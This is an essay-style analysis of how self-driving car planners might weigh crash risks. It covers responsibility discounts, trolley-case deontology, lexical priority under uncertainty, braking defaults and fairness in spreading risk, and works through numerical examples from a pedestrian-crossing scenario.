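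$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula describes a bad case, in which the front car brakes as hard as *b*<sub>max</sub>. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, during which it may be speeding up at *a*<sub>accel</sub>, and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until it stops. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

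*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car at a safe distance from the one ahead may accelerate and brake freely within its limits. If the gap becomes too small, it must carry out a set manoeuvre called the proper response, which here means braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, warns that proper responses can be harsh, making the ride less comfortable and using more fuel. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can prove that a car that always responds properly will never run into the car in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than assumed.

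They prefer a proof of safety to test mileage because human driving causes only about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing by testing alone that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every software change.

Both the proof and the verdict about responsibility depend on the assumed numbers. If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s², above the assumed limit of 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it without having broken any rule. Raising the limit to 10 m/s² lengthens the safe distance to about 34 metres. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly lengthens it to about 54 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that specifies which assumptions about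 other road users a safety model should include but does not set their values.

RSS does, in one respect, put more of the burden on whoever is in the wrong. If two cars are heading towards each other in the same lane, both have to brake, but the one on the wrong side has to brake harder. RSS limits conduct without ranking people, so the wrong-way driver's life doesn't count for less.

In the crossing case, the fifth rule would not require the car to swerve, because either swerve could cause another crash. The car would brake in its lane, as it would if it gave much less weight to harm to the crossers. But the other rules also make the car's own part in creating the danger relevant, and the case doesn't specify that. If parked vans hid the crossing and the car approached too fast, it helped to create the danger.

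A car designed only to avoid fault might not prevent crashes that it could. Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that planners based solely on responsibility could prioritize avoiding blame over avoiding accidents. The fifth rule is meant to prevent this, but it gives little guidance when every option could hurt somebody.

### A discount in the cost function

The Munich planner uses responsibility in the way Kauppinen suggests, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite him for it. The planner starts with everyone's average risk and subtracts an amount for each responsible person, so that person's risk counts for less. Three kinds of responsibility can lead to this discount.

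The first is breaking traffic rules. The software works out each road user's reachable set, the area they could physically and legally reach by a given moment. A person may be responsible for a predicted collision only if it lies outside that area. While the light is red, the crossers' legal area would end at the kerb, so the planner would treat them as responsible for a collision on the crossing.

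The second kind of discount depends on mass and speed. Drivers of cars and trucks get a small discount even if they drive perfectly, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road than a bicycle does. This builds a weak form of user liability into the planner. In the crossing case, if nobody else had a discount, a discount of more than about 0.14 on the passenger would make the car steer into the barrier. The third kind depends on how much room each person had to act. In a rear-end collision, for example, the driver behind usually had more chance to prevent the crash.

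Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that a discount will deter pedestrians from deliberately stepping out in front of self-driving cars. It would probably have little effect, because the discount matters only when the car has to trade one person's risk against something else, and a car with plenty of room will stop anyway.

The formula in their 2022 preprint has a serious flaw. Leaving out the terms for the planner's other principles, the cost is

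$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \;-\; \sum_i r_i R_i\right)$$

where *n* is the number of road users and *w*<sub>B</sub> is a weight. The first sum is divided by *n* and the second isn't. Each person's risk is therefore multiplied by 1/*n* − *r*<sub>i</sub>, which is negative whenever the discount is greater than 1/*n*. Raising that person's risk then lowers the cost.

The table shows what happens in the crossing case if the crossers have a discount of 0.5 and *w*<sub>B</sub> is 1. It adds a fourth option, in which the car does not brake and each crosser's chance of death is 0.60.

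| Option | Cost in the preprint's formula | Cost with both sums divided by *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Carry on without braking | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| Swerve to the pavement | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Swerve into the barrier | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |

The preprint's formula favours driving at the crossers without braking. The planner's other terms, which penalise unequal risks and the worst possible harm, might prevent this, but nobody should have to rely on them. With *n* people, even a small discount has *n* times its intended effect. With four people, for example, the car would switch from steering onto the pavement to braking at a discount of 0.0625 instead of 0.25.

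This looks like a mistake rather than a deliberate choice. The preprint says that a discount of 1 would remove a person's risk from the average, which is true only if both sums are divided by *n*. It also claims that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. In his thesis the following year, Geisslinger warns that the car might deliberately endanger the responsible person, which he says would amount to punishment. He prevents this by dividing the responsibility term by *n* and keeping every discount below 1.

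A simulation with pedestrians who were responsible for the danger would probably have exposed the problem, but the team left the responsibility term out of its test in 2,000 scenarios. Geisslinger and colleagues explain that they did so because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. In a 2023 press release, their university, TUM, described variables for responsibility as part of the calculation, so readers could easily assume that the reported results cover them. The thesis also leaves the size of each discount for later research. These experiments therefore don't show whether the term would make traffic safer or fairer.

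### What a car can know about fault

Even with a correct formula, the car has to determine who is responsible. It can detect that someone is crossing on red, but Kauppinen's conditions concern what the person knew and what else she could have done. She might be careless, running from an attacker, or a small child. Kauppinen thinks this will prevent cars in the near future from fulfilling the duty he proposes. Cameras and software have improved since he wrote, when test cars still occasionally misread traffic lights, but a clearer image doesn't show why someone is crossing.

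A car can also misjudge fault because its sensors cover only part of the road. Geisslinger gives the example of a vehicle that seems to be driving irresponsibly but is reacting properly to another vehicle out of their range. The planner would then give less weight to the risk faced by a driver who had done nothing wrong.

Geisslinger and colleagues accept that their software will make such mistakes, but argue that imperfect information is no reason to leave ethics out. The software could account for the uncertainty by using a smaller discount. Suppose that a reckless crosser should get a discount of 0.5 and an innocent one none, and that the car cannot tell them apart. If half of the people who cross on red are reckless, the average discount is 0.25, at which braking and swerving onto the pavement score equally in the crossing case. If only four in ten are reckless, the average is 0.20 and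 the car swerves. An average discount still gives too little protection to every innocent person who crosses on red.

It might be easy to program a car to give full weight to harm to anyone who looks like a young child, even if they caused the danger. But this would treat people differently by age, which Germany's ethics commission ruled out for unavoidable accidents, and the car would have to guess the ages of short adults and tall children. Relying on appearance is a problem more generally. In Reckless, Ricky works out what is going on from the men's appearance and the time of year. A company that trained its cars to recognise drunken students by their clothes would soon be making similar guesses about everyone else.

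Kauppinen considers making people drive where collisions with pedestrians are likely, because people judge others' intentions better than self-driving cars do. He expects this to cause more accidents overall but save some innocent lives. People would have to drive the whole stretch, since Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that an idle user could stay alert enough to take over in an emergency. They cite German figures of about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, and expect self-driving cars to have even fewer. Even an attentive driver usually has a second or less to react, and acts by reflex. Drivers' better judgement of people is a weak reason to accept more crashes if they rarely have time to use it.

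### Death and jaywalking

A pedestrian who crosses on red normally faces a small fine at most. A discount that makes the car brake towards the crossers instead of swerving can lead to their deaths, which seems far out of proportion. Geisslinger expects people to see the responsibility term as a kind of punishment and suggests presenting it more positively, as the responsibility that right-of-way rules already give people for avoiding a collision.

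The car behaves the same way whether its designer counts each crosser's risk at two thirds of its normal weight or keeps the crossers' risk at normal weight and counts everyone else's at one and a half times, because both methods rank the car's options in the same order. A designer therefore cannot protect innocent people more without protecting the crossers less by comparison.

Kauppinen's better answer is that liability is not a penalty for crossing on red. Somebody will face a serious risk of death whatever the car does, and if death is disproportionate for someone who crossed on red, it is even more so for someone standing on a pavement.

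That answer works only if the harms on each side are similar. McMahan accepts that an innocent person should take on some of the harm when the other party is only slightly responsible. Suppose a pedestrian could save her life either by killing the careful driver or by diverting his car so that he lost a leg and she lost a finger. Kauppinen thinks she should divert the car. Similarly, suppose that swerving onto the pavement would give the person there a 30% chance of a broken wrist and nothing worse. The crossers' mistake would then be a poor reason to leave each of them with a 20% chance of death. A moderate discount can allow for this. With a discount of 0.5, the expected harm from braking still counts as 0.20 deaths, while a 30% chance of a wrist injury counts as 0.003 if the injury is a hundredth as bad as death. The strict duty never to shift risk from a liable person to an innocent one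 would keep the car in its lane, unless the size of the difference in harm is among the considerations that can override it.

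## Whether steering danger at someone is worse than letting it fall

Suppose the two people crossing had a green light. No responsibility discount would apply to them, and swerving onto the pavement would again cause the fewest expected deaths. Many people would still object to driving at the person standing there instead of braking, because it moves the danger from people who already face it to someone who was safe. A moral theory is deontological if it holds that an act like this can be wrong even when it has the best outcome.

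### Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander

One possible objection to the swerve comes from the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that people intend, as a goal or as a means to one, from harm that they only foresee. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot tested the doctrine with two cases that *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) relates to self-driving cars. In one, a judge considers having an innocent person executed to prevent riots. In the other, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people, onto a track where it will kill one. The judge's plan works only if the innocent person dies, whereas the driver's would still work if the one person jumped clear. Under the doctrine, the execution is therefore wrong, but the driver may steer.

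Foot concluded that intention explains little about these verdicts. She instead distinguished negative duties not to harm people from positive duties to help them, and held that negative duties are stronger. The judge would break a negative duty in order to help others. The driver will kill somebody on either track, so he faces two conflicting negative duties and may choose the lesser harm.

Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in 1985 that Foot's account gives the wrong answer when a bystander controls the switch. A bystander who does nothing only fails to help the five, so on Foot's account she may not kill the one. Thomson thought the bystander was permitted to flip the switch, but not to push the man off the footbridge. In a study that Hölzer cites, about 90% of participants accepted flipping the switch and only about 10% accepted the push. A common explanation is that the switch redirects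 an existing threat, while the push uses the man's body to stop it.

In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the one person. She imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto herself. Morality doesn't require the bystander to make that sacrifice, but Thomson argued that if she would not give up her own life for the five, she may not make a stranger give up his. Thomson still thought that Foot's driver may turn the trolley, because he would otherwise kill five people himself.

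### Whether a programmed car can merely allow harm

A self-driving car at the crossing seems much closer to the driver than to the bystander. If it brakes and fails to stop, it has run the crossers over, not merely failed to rescue them. Foot's account then allows the car to choose the lesser harm, 0.30 expected deaths on the pavement. The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives the person on the pavement no special protection.

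None of a planner's candidate trajectories amounts to doing nothing, which supports this reading. Engineers design braking in advance just as they design swerving, and a company that calls braking the default has chosen that default.

Redirection is easier to apply to a machine because it concerns where the danger goes rather than what anyone intends, so it doesn't require a theory of machine agency. It does require a reference path, such as braking in lane. For each trajectory, the software can compare a person's risk with the risk they would face on the reference path. If the trajectory raises that risk, it steers danger towards that person.

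Redirection also matters practically, because people can keep out of danger only if they know roughly where it will be. Someone who stays on the pavement relies on cars staying on the road, and that precaution becomes less useful if a fleet leaves the road whenever doing so would harm fewer people. This is a strong reason to protect the person on the pavement from the consequences of others' jaywalking, but a much weaker one if the people crossing have a green light, because they relied on the rules too. That leaves the intuition that creating a new victim is worse than failing to spare an existing one, and philosophers have not agreed on what justifies it.

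A car has no intentions, but engineers can still check whether its plan depends on hurting someone. They can remove the person from the simulated scene and score the manoeuvre again. Swerving onto the pavement scores even better if the pavement is empty, so the harm there is a side effect and the doctrine of double effect doesn't rule it out. If a manoeuvre scores worse without the person, the plan relied on that person being there. The flawed responsibility formula in the Munich preprint would fail this test, because it gave a trajectory a better score when the crossers' risk rose.

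A case from Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book on self-driving cars Hölzer reviews, is awkward for this test. The brakes of an empty car fail as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to redirect a small self-driving car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this would be as wrong as pushing the man off the footbridge. But the small car would stop the runaway car just as well without its passenger, so the passenger's death is, strictly, a side effect. A designer who agrees with them needs a broader rule, perhaps one against using an occupied vehicle as an obstacle.

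### A weight, a constraint or a lexical priority

The mildest way to build a duty against redirection into a cost function is to give extra weight to harm that the car steers towards someone. If *S* is the set of people the trajectory steers danger towards, the cost is

$$J = \sum_{i \notin S} R_i + k \sum_{i \in S} R_i$$

When *k* is 1, the duty has no effect. Swerving to the pavement has a penalty of 0.30*k* and braking has a penalty of 0.40, so braking is the better choice once *k* exceeds 1.33.

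The result also depends on whether *S* includes the passenger. Hitting the barrier exposes her to a danger she would not face if the car stayed in its lane. If *S* includes her, the barrier counts as 0.35*k*, which is always more than the pavement, and the car brakes whenever *k* is above 1.33. A designer might leave her out because the danger comes from her own vehicle. The barrier then counts as 0.35 whatever *k* is, so the car chooses the pavement when *k* is below 1.17 and the barrier when *k* is above it, and never brakes in lane.

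A stricter option is to put the duty in the planner's filter as a constraint. The table shows both methods.

| Rule | Brake in lane | Swerve to the pavement | Swerve into the barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty (*k* = 1) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Pavement |
| *k* = 1.5 for people outside the car | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Barrier |
| *k* = 1.5 for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.525 | Brake |
| No swerving at people outside the car | 0.40 | Barred | 0.35 | Barrier |
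| No swerving at anyone | 0.40 | Barred | Barred | Brake |

The weight has the same effect as the harm penalty that Richens and colleagues propose. If braking is the default action, their *λ* equals *k* − 1, which is why braking scored higher in the earlier calculation once *λ* exceeded one third.

Opinions about trolley cases suggest that a single *k* is not enough. It has to be below 5 to permit killing one person at the switch to save five, but above 5 to forbid doing the same on the footbridge. Someone who accepts both verdicts needs a moderate weight for redirecting a threat and a much heavier one for using a person to stop it. These bounds come from cases of certain death, and people's judgements about risks on the road may differ.

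With any finite weight *k*, the car will swerve if enough people are crossing. When *k* is 2, the weighted risk of swerving onto the pavement is 0.60, so the car brakes for two crossers but swerves for four, whose total risk is 0.80. Some deontologists welcome this because they think the duty not to harm is strong but not unlimited. Others would say that the person on the pavement has a right that a fourth crosser can't cancel, so they need a constraint instead of a weight.

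A constraint requires a precise definition of a swerve. Suppose the filter rejects any trajectory that departs from the previous one by more than half a metre. A planner that recalculates ten times a second could then shift the car's path 20 centimetres towards the pavement in each cycle, or two metres in a second, without breaking the rule. Measuring from the edge of the lane would prevent this.

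The third method, lexical priority, ranks the duty above everything else without removing any options. Each trajectory gets a pair of numbers, and the planner compares the second numbers only if the first are tied. Let the first number be minus the expected deaths from steering danger at people, and the second minus all expected deaths. If the passenger counts as someone danger can be steered at, braking scores ⟨0, −0.40⟩, the pavement ⟨−0.30, −0.30⟩ and the barrier ⟨−0.35, −0.35⟩. Braking has the highest first number, so the planner chooses it.

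In this case lexical priority and the strict constraint agree. They differ when every trajectory steers danger at somebody, such as when the lane ahead is blocked and the brakes have failed. The strict constraint then rejects every trajectory and leaves the planner without guidance, while lexical priority selects the one that breaks the duty least. Some planners rank longer lists of rules in the same way.

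### How well duties fit into utilities

In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue that standard decision theory is not limited to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. It can also accommodate plausible versions of other ethical theories, though not every version equally well. They also warn that a model may identify the right act but lose the reasons for it. Writing a duty as a number may therefore seem to miss the point of having duties. For example, a planner with *k* at 1.5 brakes, but its code doesn't show whether *k* was set out of respect for the person on the pavement, fear of a lawsuit or doubts about the steering.

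In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar tries to build a decision theory for deontologists. He points out that the description of an outcome can include how it came about, so the death of a person on the pavement because the car steered at him can have a lower utility than a death that happens some other way. Lazar thinks deontologists can accept ordinary decision theory's claims that we can compare the strength of the reasons for and against an act, and that we should weight each reason by the probability that it applies.

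Lazar does not think people who believe in such duties should accept the usual defence of maximising expected utility, that it produces the best results in the long run, because a better total over many choices doesn't justify breaking a duty to one person now. This limits what Thoma's fleet view can establish. The figures for 100,000 lane changes show which policy kills fewer people, but someone who believes in a duty not to redirect danger can accept the figures and still reject that policy.

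A utility function that penalises violations can also favour committing one violation to prevent two. For example, a car might swerve at one pedestrian to stop two other cars from swerving at two more. Most deontologists think that each agent must attend to its own conduct first. Lazar's solution uses agent-relative reasons, which give an agent more reason to avoid killing someone than to prevent others from doing so. A person can follow this rule easily enough, but applying it to cars depends on whether the agent is the individual car or the company. If the same company programmed all three cars, all three violations are arguably its own, and one might look better than two, though some deontologists would still reject the swerve.

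Permissions are harder to include in a utility function than duties. Lazar gives the example of having the last ticket to a play that somebody else would enjoy slightly more. Giving the ticket away would have the better outcome, but he sees nothing wrong with keeping it. A rule that always selects the option with the highest expected utility would require him to give it away.

Lazar uses three trolley cases to show that giving one's own interests more weight doesn't explain when one may steer danger at someone. You may turn a trolley away from ten people even though it will kill two. If you can save either your son from one trolley or ten strangers from another, you may save your son. But you may not save your son by turning a trolley onto two people.

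Suppose we try to reproduce these verdicts with a weight *w* on the son's death and a weight *k* on the death of anyone you steer at. Killing two to save ten is permissible only if 2*k* is at most 10. Saving the son instead of ten strangers is permissible only if *w* is at least 10. If killing two to save him is wrong, *w* must be less than 2*k*, and so less than 10. No values of *w* and *k* satisfy all these conditions.

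Lazar explains this by saying that reasons can justify an act without requiring it. He proposes that an act is permissible if no alternative is expected to be better, or if every better alternative would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or would be better only for the agent. This restores the right to keep the ticket. But such permissions can violate a condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In an example from Frances Kamm, you may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment. It doesn't follow that you may play golf rather than keep the appointment.

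Lazar criticises Colyvan, Cox and Steele for neglecting such permissions and for assuming, without argument, that deontologists should adopt orthodox decision theory. He also thinks the project matters for machines, because without a deontological alternative, future AI agents will all be consequentialists. But his rule alone could not control a car, because it may permit either braking or hitting the barrier. A person would have to choose between them, perhaps with a setting before the trip.

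### When a violation is only possible

An absolute ban on killing innocent people is easy to follow if we know who will die, but a planner almost always has to work with probabilities. The probabilities in the Munich planner's bell-shaped forecasts never quite reach zero, so almost every steering movement slightly raises somebody's estimated chance of death. A rule against any manoeuvre that might kill an innocent person would therefore forbid almost all steering.

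In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) made this problem a standard objection to absolute prohibitions. In one of their cases, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. In his thesis *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) traces the worry to Robert Nozick and describes Shelly Kagan's view that deontologists must forbid every risk of a violation, forbid none, or forbid only risks above some arbitrary threshold.

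Applying the ban only when a violation is certain would make it useless, because hardly anything on a road is certain. A probability threshold avoids this problem, but it can permit two manoeuvres separately and forbid them together. Suppose a car may steer towards a place only if the chance of killing somebody there is below 1%. The rule permits two manoeuvres that each have a 0.7% chance of killing a different person. The chance that at least one of them dies is about 1.4%, so if the threshold also applies to the pair, the car may not make both manoeuvres.

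Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that rights belong to individuals. Neither person has faced a risk above the threshold, and the pair has no separate right. This removes the contradiction, and it also implies that we should add up the risks to each person. Someone who waits at a dangerous corner every day could therefore have a complaint even if no single car exceeded the threshold.

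The reply is weaker when applied to a whole fleet. If cars expose a million different people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, about one person will die, even though nobody's right was violated under the threshold rule. A regulator would still want to know about that death. A threshold on individual risk therefore works better alongside a count of deaths than as a substitute for it.

Lexical priority faces a similar problem if it is represented in an obvious way, by giving a violation infinite negative utility. Every option with any chance of a violation then scores minus infinity. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) imagines a doctor with three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. With an infinite penalty, all three have the same expected utility, so the doctor may use any of them.

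Scoring outcomes with pairs of numbers solves this problem. If death scores ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache ⟨0, −1⟩, the drugs score ⟨−0.2, 0⟩, ⟨−0.01, 0⟩ and ⟨−0.00000001, 0⟩, and the doctor should use the last. This approach gives up continuity, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, which concerns gambles between a better and a worse option. Lee-Stronach argues that absolutists can drop continuity and still choose systematically under risk.

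But the pairs still give too much weight to tiny risks. Smith points out that they would rule out driving to a pharmacy for a friend's headache tablets, however small the chance of a fatal crash. Suppose a self-driving car could avoid the two crossers by steering onto an apparently empty verge, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a hidden person. The verge scores ⟨−0.000001, −0.000001⟩ and braking scores ⟨0, −0.40⟩. The car would brake, even though braking has 400,000 times as many expected deaths.

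In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach defends lexical priorities against the charge that they must lead to such unacceptable choices. His solution, which Smith adapts, is to ignore risks below a small threshold. If the car ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 100,000, the verge scores ⟨0, 0⟩ and the car takes it.

If a planner ignores risks below some threshold, its verdict can depend on how finely the software describes the world. Suppose the chance of killing a hidden person on the verge is 1 in 20,000, which is too high to ignore. If the planner divides the verge into ten cells and treats a fatal collision in each as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of 1 in 200,000, which is low enough to ignore, so the planner ignores the whole danger. Smith raises the problem with a pile of pills, several of them poisoned, and Lazar with the many ways the weather could endanger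 a firefighter. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers this dependence unavoidable and argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously undermines rational choice.

Smith's remedy is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Dividing the verge into smaller cells wouldn't make a person standing there any more abnormal. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does something similar, since it disregards the possibility that the front car will brake harder than the assumed limit, however probable that is. But a planner that forecasts probabilities would need a separate measure of abnormality, and somebody would have to decide whether a child behind a hedge counts as normal.

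Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. One way is to cap how much lesser harms can count in total. If all the headaches in the world could never count for more than a tenth of a death, preventing them would never justify a certain killing, but preventing enough of them would justify a 5% risk of one. For a fleet, the cap has to apply to all trips together. If delay could count for up to a millionth of a death on each trip, saving time on a billion trips could justify 1,000 deaths.

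Under any of these replies, an engineer who wants an absolute ban has to choose a threshold, a way of dividing up outcomes or a ceiling, and each choice affects how many people die. A finite *k* avoids these problems because a tiny risk of a violation adds only a tiny penalty. With *k* at 1,000, taking the verge in the one-in-a-million case would add a penalty of 0.001, and the car would still do it. But with a finite *k*, enough people in danger can always outweigh the duty.

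### Braking as the default

Engineers have a different reason to keep the car in its lane. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote his article as a doctoral student, argues that braking should be the default response in a crash. His main reason is that a car can predict little about the results of a swerve.

A swerve is justified on grounds of harm only if the car can estimate the extra danger reliably. Other road users, including some the sensors haven't detected, may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may meet a different surface, lose some control, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer also notes that current systems cannot always count the people in front of them and are worse at detecting small people, such as children. A car that swerves to endanger one person instead of two might therefore have miscounted.

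Existing regulation points the same way. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows an evasive manoeuvre only under three conditions:

- It is at least as safe for the car's occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

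Neither swerve in the crossing case would pass, because mounting the pavement carries a serious risk of hitting somebody and hitting the barrier is far less safe for the passenger than braking. The regulation was written for motorway systems that still need a person ready to take over, not for pedestrian crossings. Hölzer thinks its logic also applies to more automated cars, because a request to take over moments before a crash is pointless, so the car has to decide alone in either case. He adds that Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires cars to avoid and reduce harm, and that swerving can do this only if its result is foreseeable enough.

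Some of his other arguments are weaker. He points out that people who obey the rules would often suffer for the mistakes of those who don't, but this is an argument about responsibility, and it fails when the crossers have a green light. He also suggests that we could stop treating redirection as an option, since no explanation of why it is permissible has convinced many philosophers. But redirection could be permissible even if no one has yet explained why, and the view that it is impermissible also lacks an agreed explanation.

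Uncertainty alone doesn't favour braking, because an estimate can be too high as well as too low, and a planner that averages over the possibilities already accounts for this. If the 0.30 on the pavement includes the chance of skidding or missing someone, an additional preference for braking counts the same danger twice. Hölzer's argument works if cars tend to underestimate the danger of swerving. That seems likely for manoeuvres that leave the road, since the estimate leaves out anyone the car hasn't detected and the software has less data on grass and kerbs than on tarmac. It is less likely for a move into an adjacent lane that the sensors show is empty, which Regulation 157 allows.

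In the crossing case, braking and steering onto the pavement score equally if the true risk on the pavement is a third higher than the car's estimate. Correcting the estimate has the same effect as setting *k* at 1.33. An engineer who distrusts the estimate and a philosopher who thinks redirection is wrong could therefore write the same number into the cost function. But better sensors and test data should lead the engineer to lower that number, without giving the philosopher any reason to change it.

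## How risk should be spread among people

A duty not to redirect danger protects people who would otherwise be safe, but a manoeuvre can also seem unfair simply because one person bears nearly all of its risk. Suppose a car can either give each of four people a 0.10 chance of death or give one of them a 0.40 chance and the others none. Both options have 0.40 expected deaths, so a utility function that counts only deaths ranks them equally. Many people would choose to spread the risk, even if nobody had caused the danger.

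Fairness in chances differs from fairness in outcomes. For example, ten people could each face a 10% chance of death in either of two cases. In the first, exactly one of them will die, chosen at random. In the second, there is a 10% chance that all ten will die and a 90% chance that all ten will live. Both cases have equal individual risks and one expected death, but only the second guarantees that everyone has the same outcome. A planner that scores options by each person's risk gives both cases the same score.

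### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected on grounds of fairness to Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism from expected utility theory. In a driving version of his case, a car is certain to kill either Ann or Ben, who are alike in every relevant way. The car can steer at Ann, or it can toss a coin and steer at whoever loses. If the two deaths are equally bad, both options have the same expected utility. Yet the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Ann a chance of surviving.

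If Ann's death and Ben's death are equally bad, then a coin toss between them should be exactly as bad as either. This follows from one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the one about mixing lotteries, and anyone who strictly prefers the toss breaks it. Diamond accepted this condition for a person's own gambles but not for choices between people.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. Ann's death after a fair toss is then a different outcome from her death without one, and a designer can give the second a lower utility. Lazar treats duties in a similar way. The reply works, but the planner must then score how it reached its decision as well as what happened in the crash, and someone must decide how many expected deaths a fair chance is worth.

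### Whether a car should ever randomise

Rasmussen (2012), in *Should the probabilities count?*, describes a debate about whether to save one person or many. Some philosophers think fairness requires a coin toss or some other lottery. Others would save the greater number but justify this without adding up people's claims.

A lottery would have attractions in the crossing case. If the car brakes with a probability of 44.7%, swerves to the pavement with 29.8% and hits the barrier with 25.5%, each of the four people has the same chance of death, about 8.9%. That is less than half the risk to the most endangered person under any single manoeuvre. The lottery has 0.357 expected deaths, so over a thousand such situations about 43 fewer people would die than if the car always braked, and about 57 more than if it always swerved to the pavement.

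But equal chances are fair only between people with equal claims, and here two of the four crossed on red while another was standing on the pavement. The chances are also equal only until the car makes the draw. If the draw selects the pavement, the person there faces a 0.30 chance of death and may not be consoled by having had an equal chance beforehand. A lottery seems easiest to defend when the car has no other reason to prefer one victim to another.

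### Penalising unequal risks

Engineers can encourage an even spread of risk without randomising. Geisslinger and colleagues include an equality term, a cost equal to the average difference in risk over all pairs of road users:

$$J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

The four people in the crossing case form six pairs. If the car brakes, each crosser's risk differs by 0.20 from the passenger's and from that of the person on the pavement, so four pairs differ by 0.20 and two don't differ. The average difference is 0.80/6, or 0.133. If the car swerves to the pavement, one person's risk differs by 0.30 from that of each of the other three, and the average is 0.90/6, or 0.150. For the barrier, the average is 1.05/6, or 0.175. Braking is the most equal option because two people share the danger.

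The equality term is zero, its best value, for any option that gives everyone the same risk, however high that risk is. If the car could put all four people at a risk of 0.40, the term would be zero, although each of them would be in more danger than under any of the three real manoeuvres. A measure of equality can therefore improve when some people become worse off and nobody becomes better off, which is known as the levelling-down problem.

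The Munich planner adds the equality term to the average risk, so a high average can outweigh a gain in equality. The table gives both terms equal weight, as Geisslinger and colleagues did in their simulations. It includes two invented options that make risk more equal only by raising it.

| Option | Average risk | Equality term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Swerve to the pavement | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
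| Swerve into the barrier | 0.088 | 0.175 | 0.263 |
| Everyone at 0.20 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Everyone at 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |

The option that gives everyone a 0.20 risk of death ranks first, even though the one that gives everyone a 0.40 risk ranks last. The top-ranked option differs from braking only in that it also endangers the passenger and the person on the pavement. This helps nobody and doubles the expected deaths from 0.40 to 0.80.

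This can happen with any number of people. If the risk to the safest of *n* people rises slightly, the average risk goes up by 1/*n* of the increase, but the equality term goes down by 2/*n* of it. The total cost therefore falls if the equality term has more than half the weight of the average. A weight of half or less prevents this. But in the crossing case, the equality term gives braking a lower total cost than swerving to the pavement only if its weight is above 1.5, so any weight large enough to change the car's choice there also rewards levelling down.

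A designer could first discard every trajectory for which another available trajectory is better for somebody and worse for nobody. That would remove the option with everyone at 0.20, because braking is better for some people and worse for nobody. It would not remove an option with everyone at 0.19, which is slightly better than braking for the crossers and much worse for the other two.

Berkey avoids the problem by ranking the reduction of deaths and injuries above equality when the two conflict. Equality then matters mainly between options that do about the same total harm. Under that ranking alone, equality would not affect the crossing case, because the three harm totals differ.

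### Helping whoever is most at risk

Another approach is to consider only the person in the most danger. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He argued that they would use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best outcome for whoever ends up worst off.

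*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) turned this into a procedure for collisions. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes the action for which the lowest of these probabilities is highest. In the crossing case, the lowest probability is 0.80 for braking, 0.70 for the pavement and 0.65 for the barrier, so the car brakes. It would still brake if there were ten crossers, each with a 0.20 risk of death, although braking would then cause 2 expected deaths and swerving to the pavement only 0.30.

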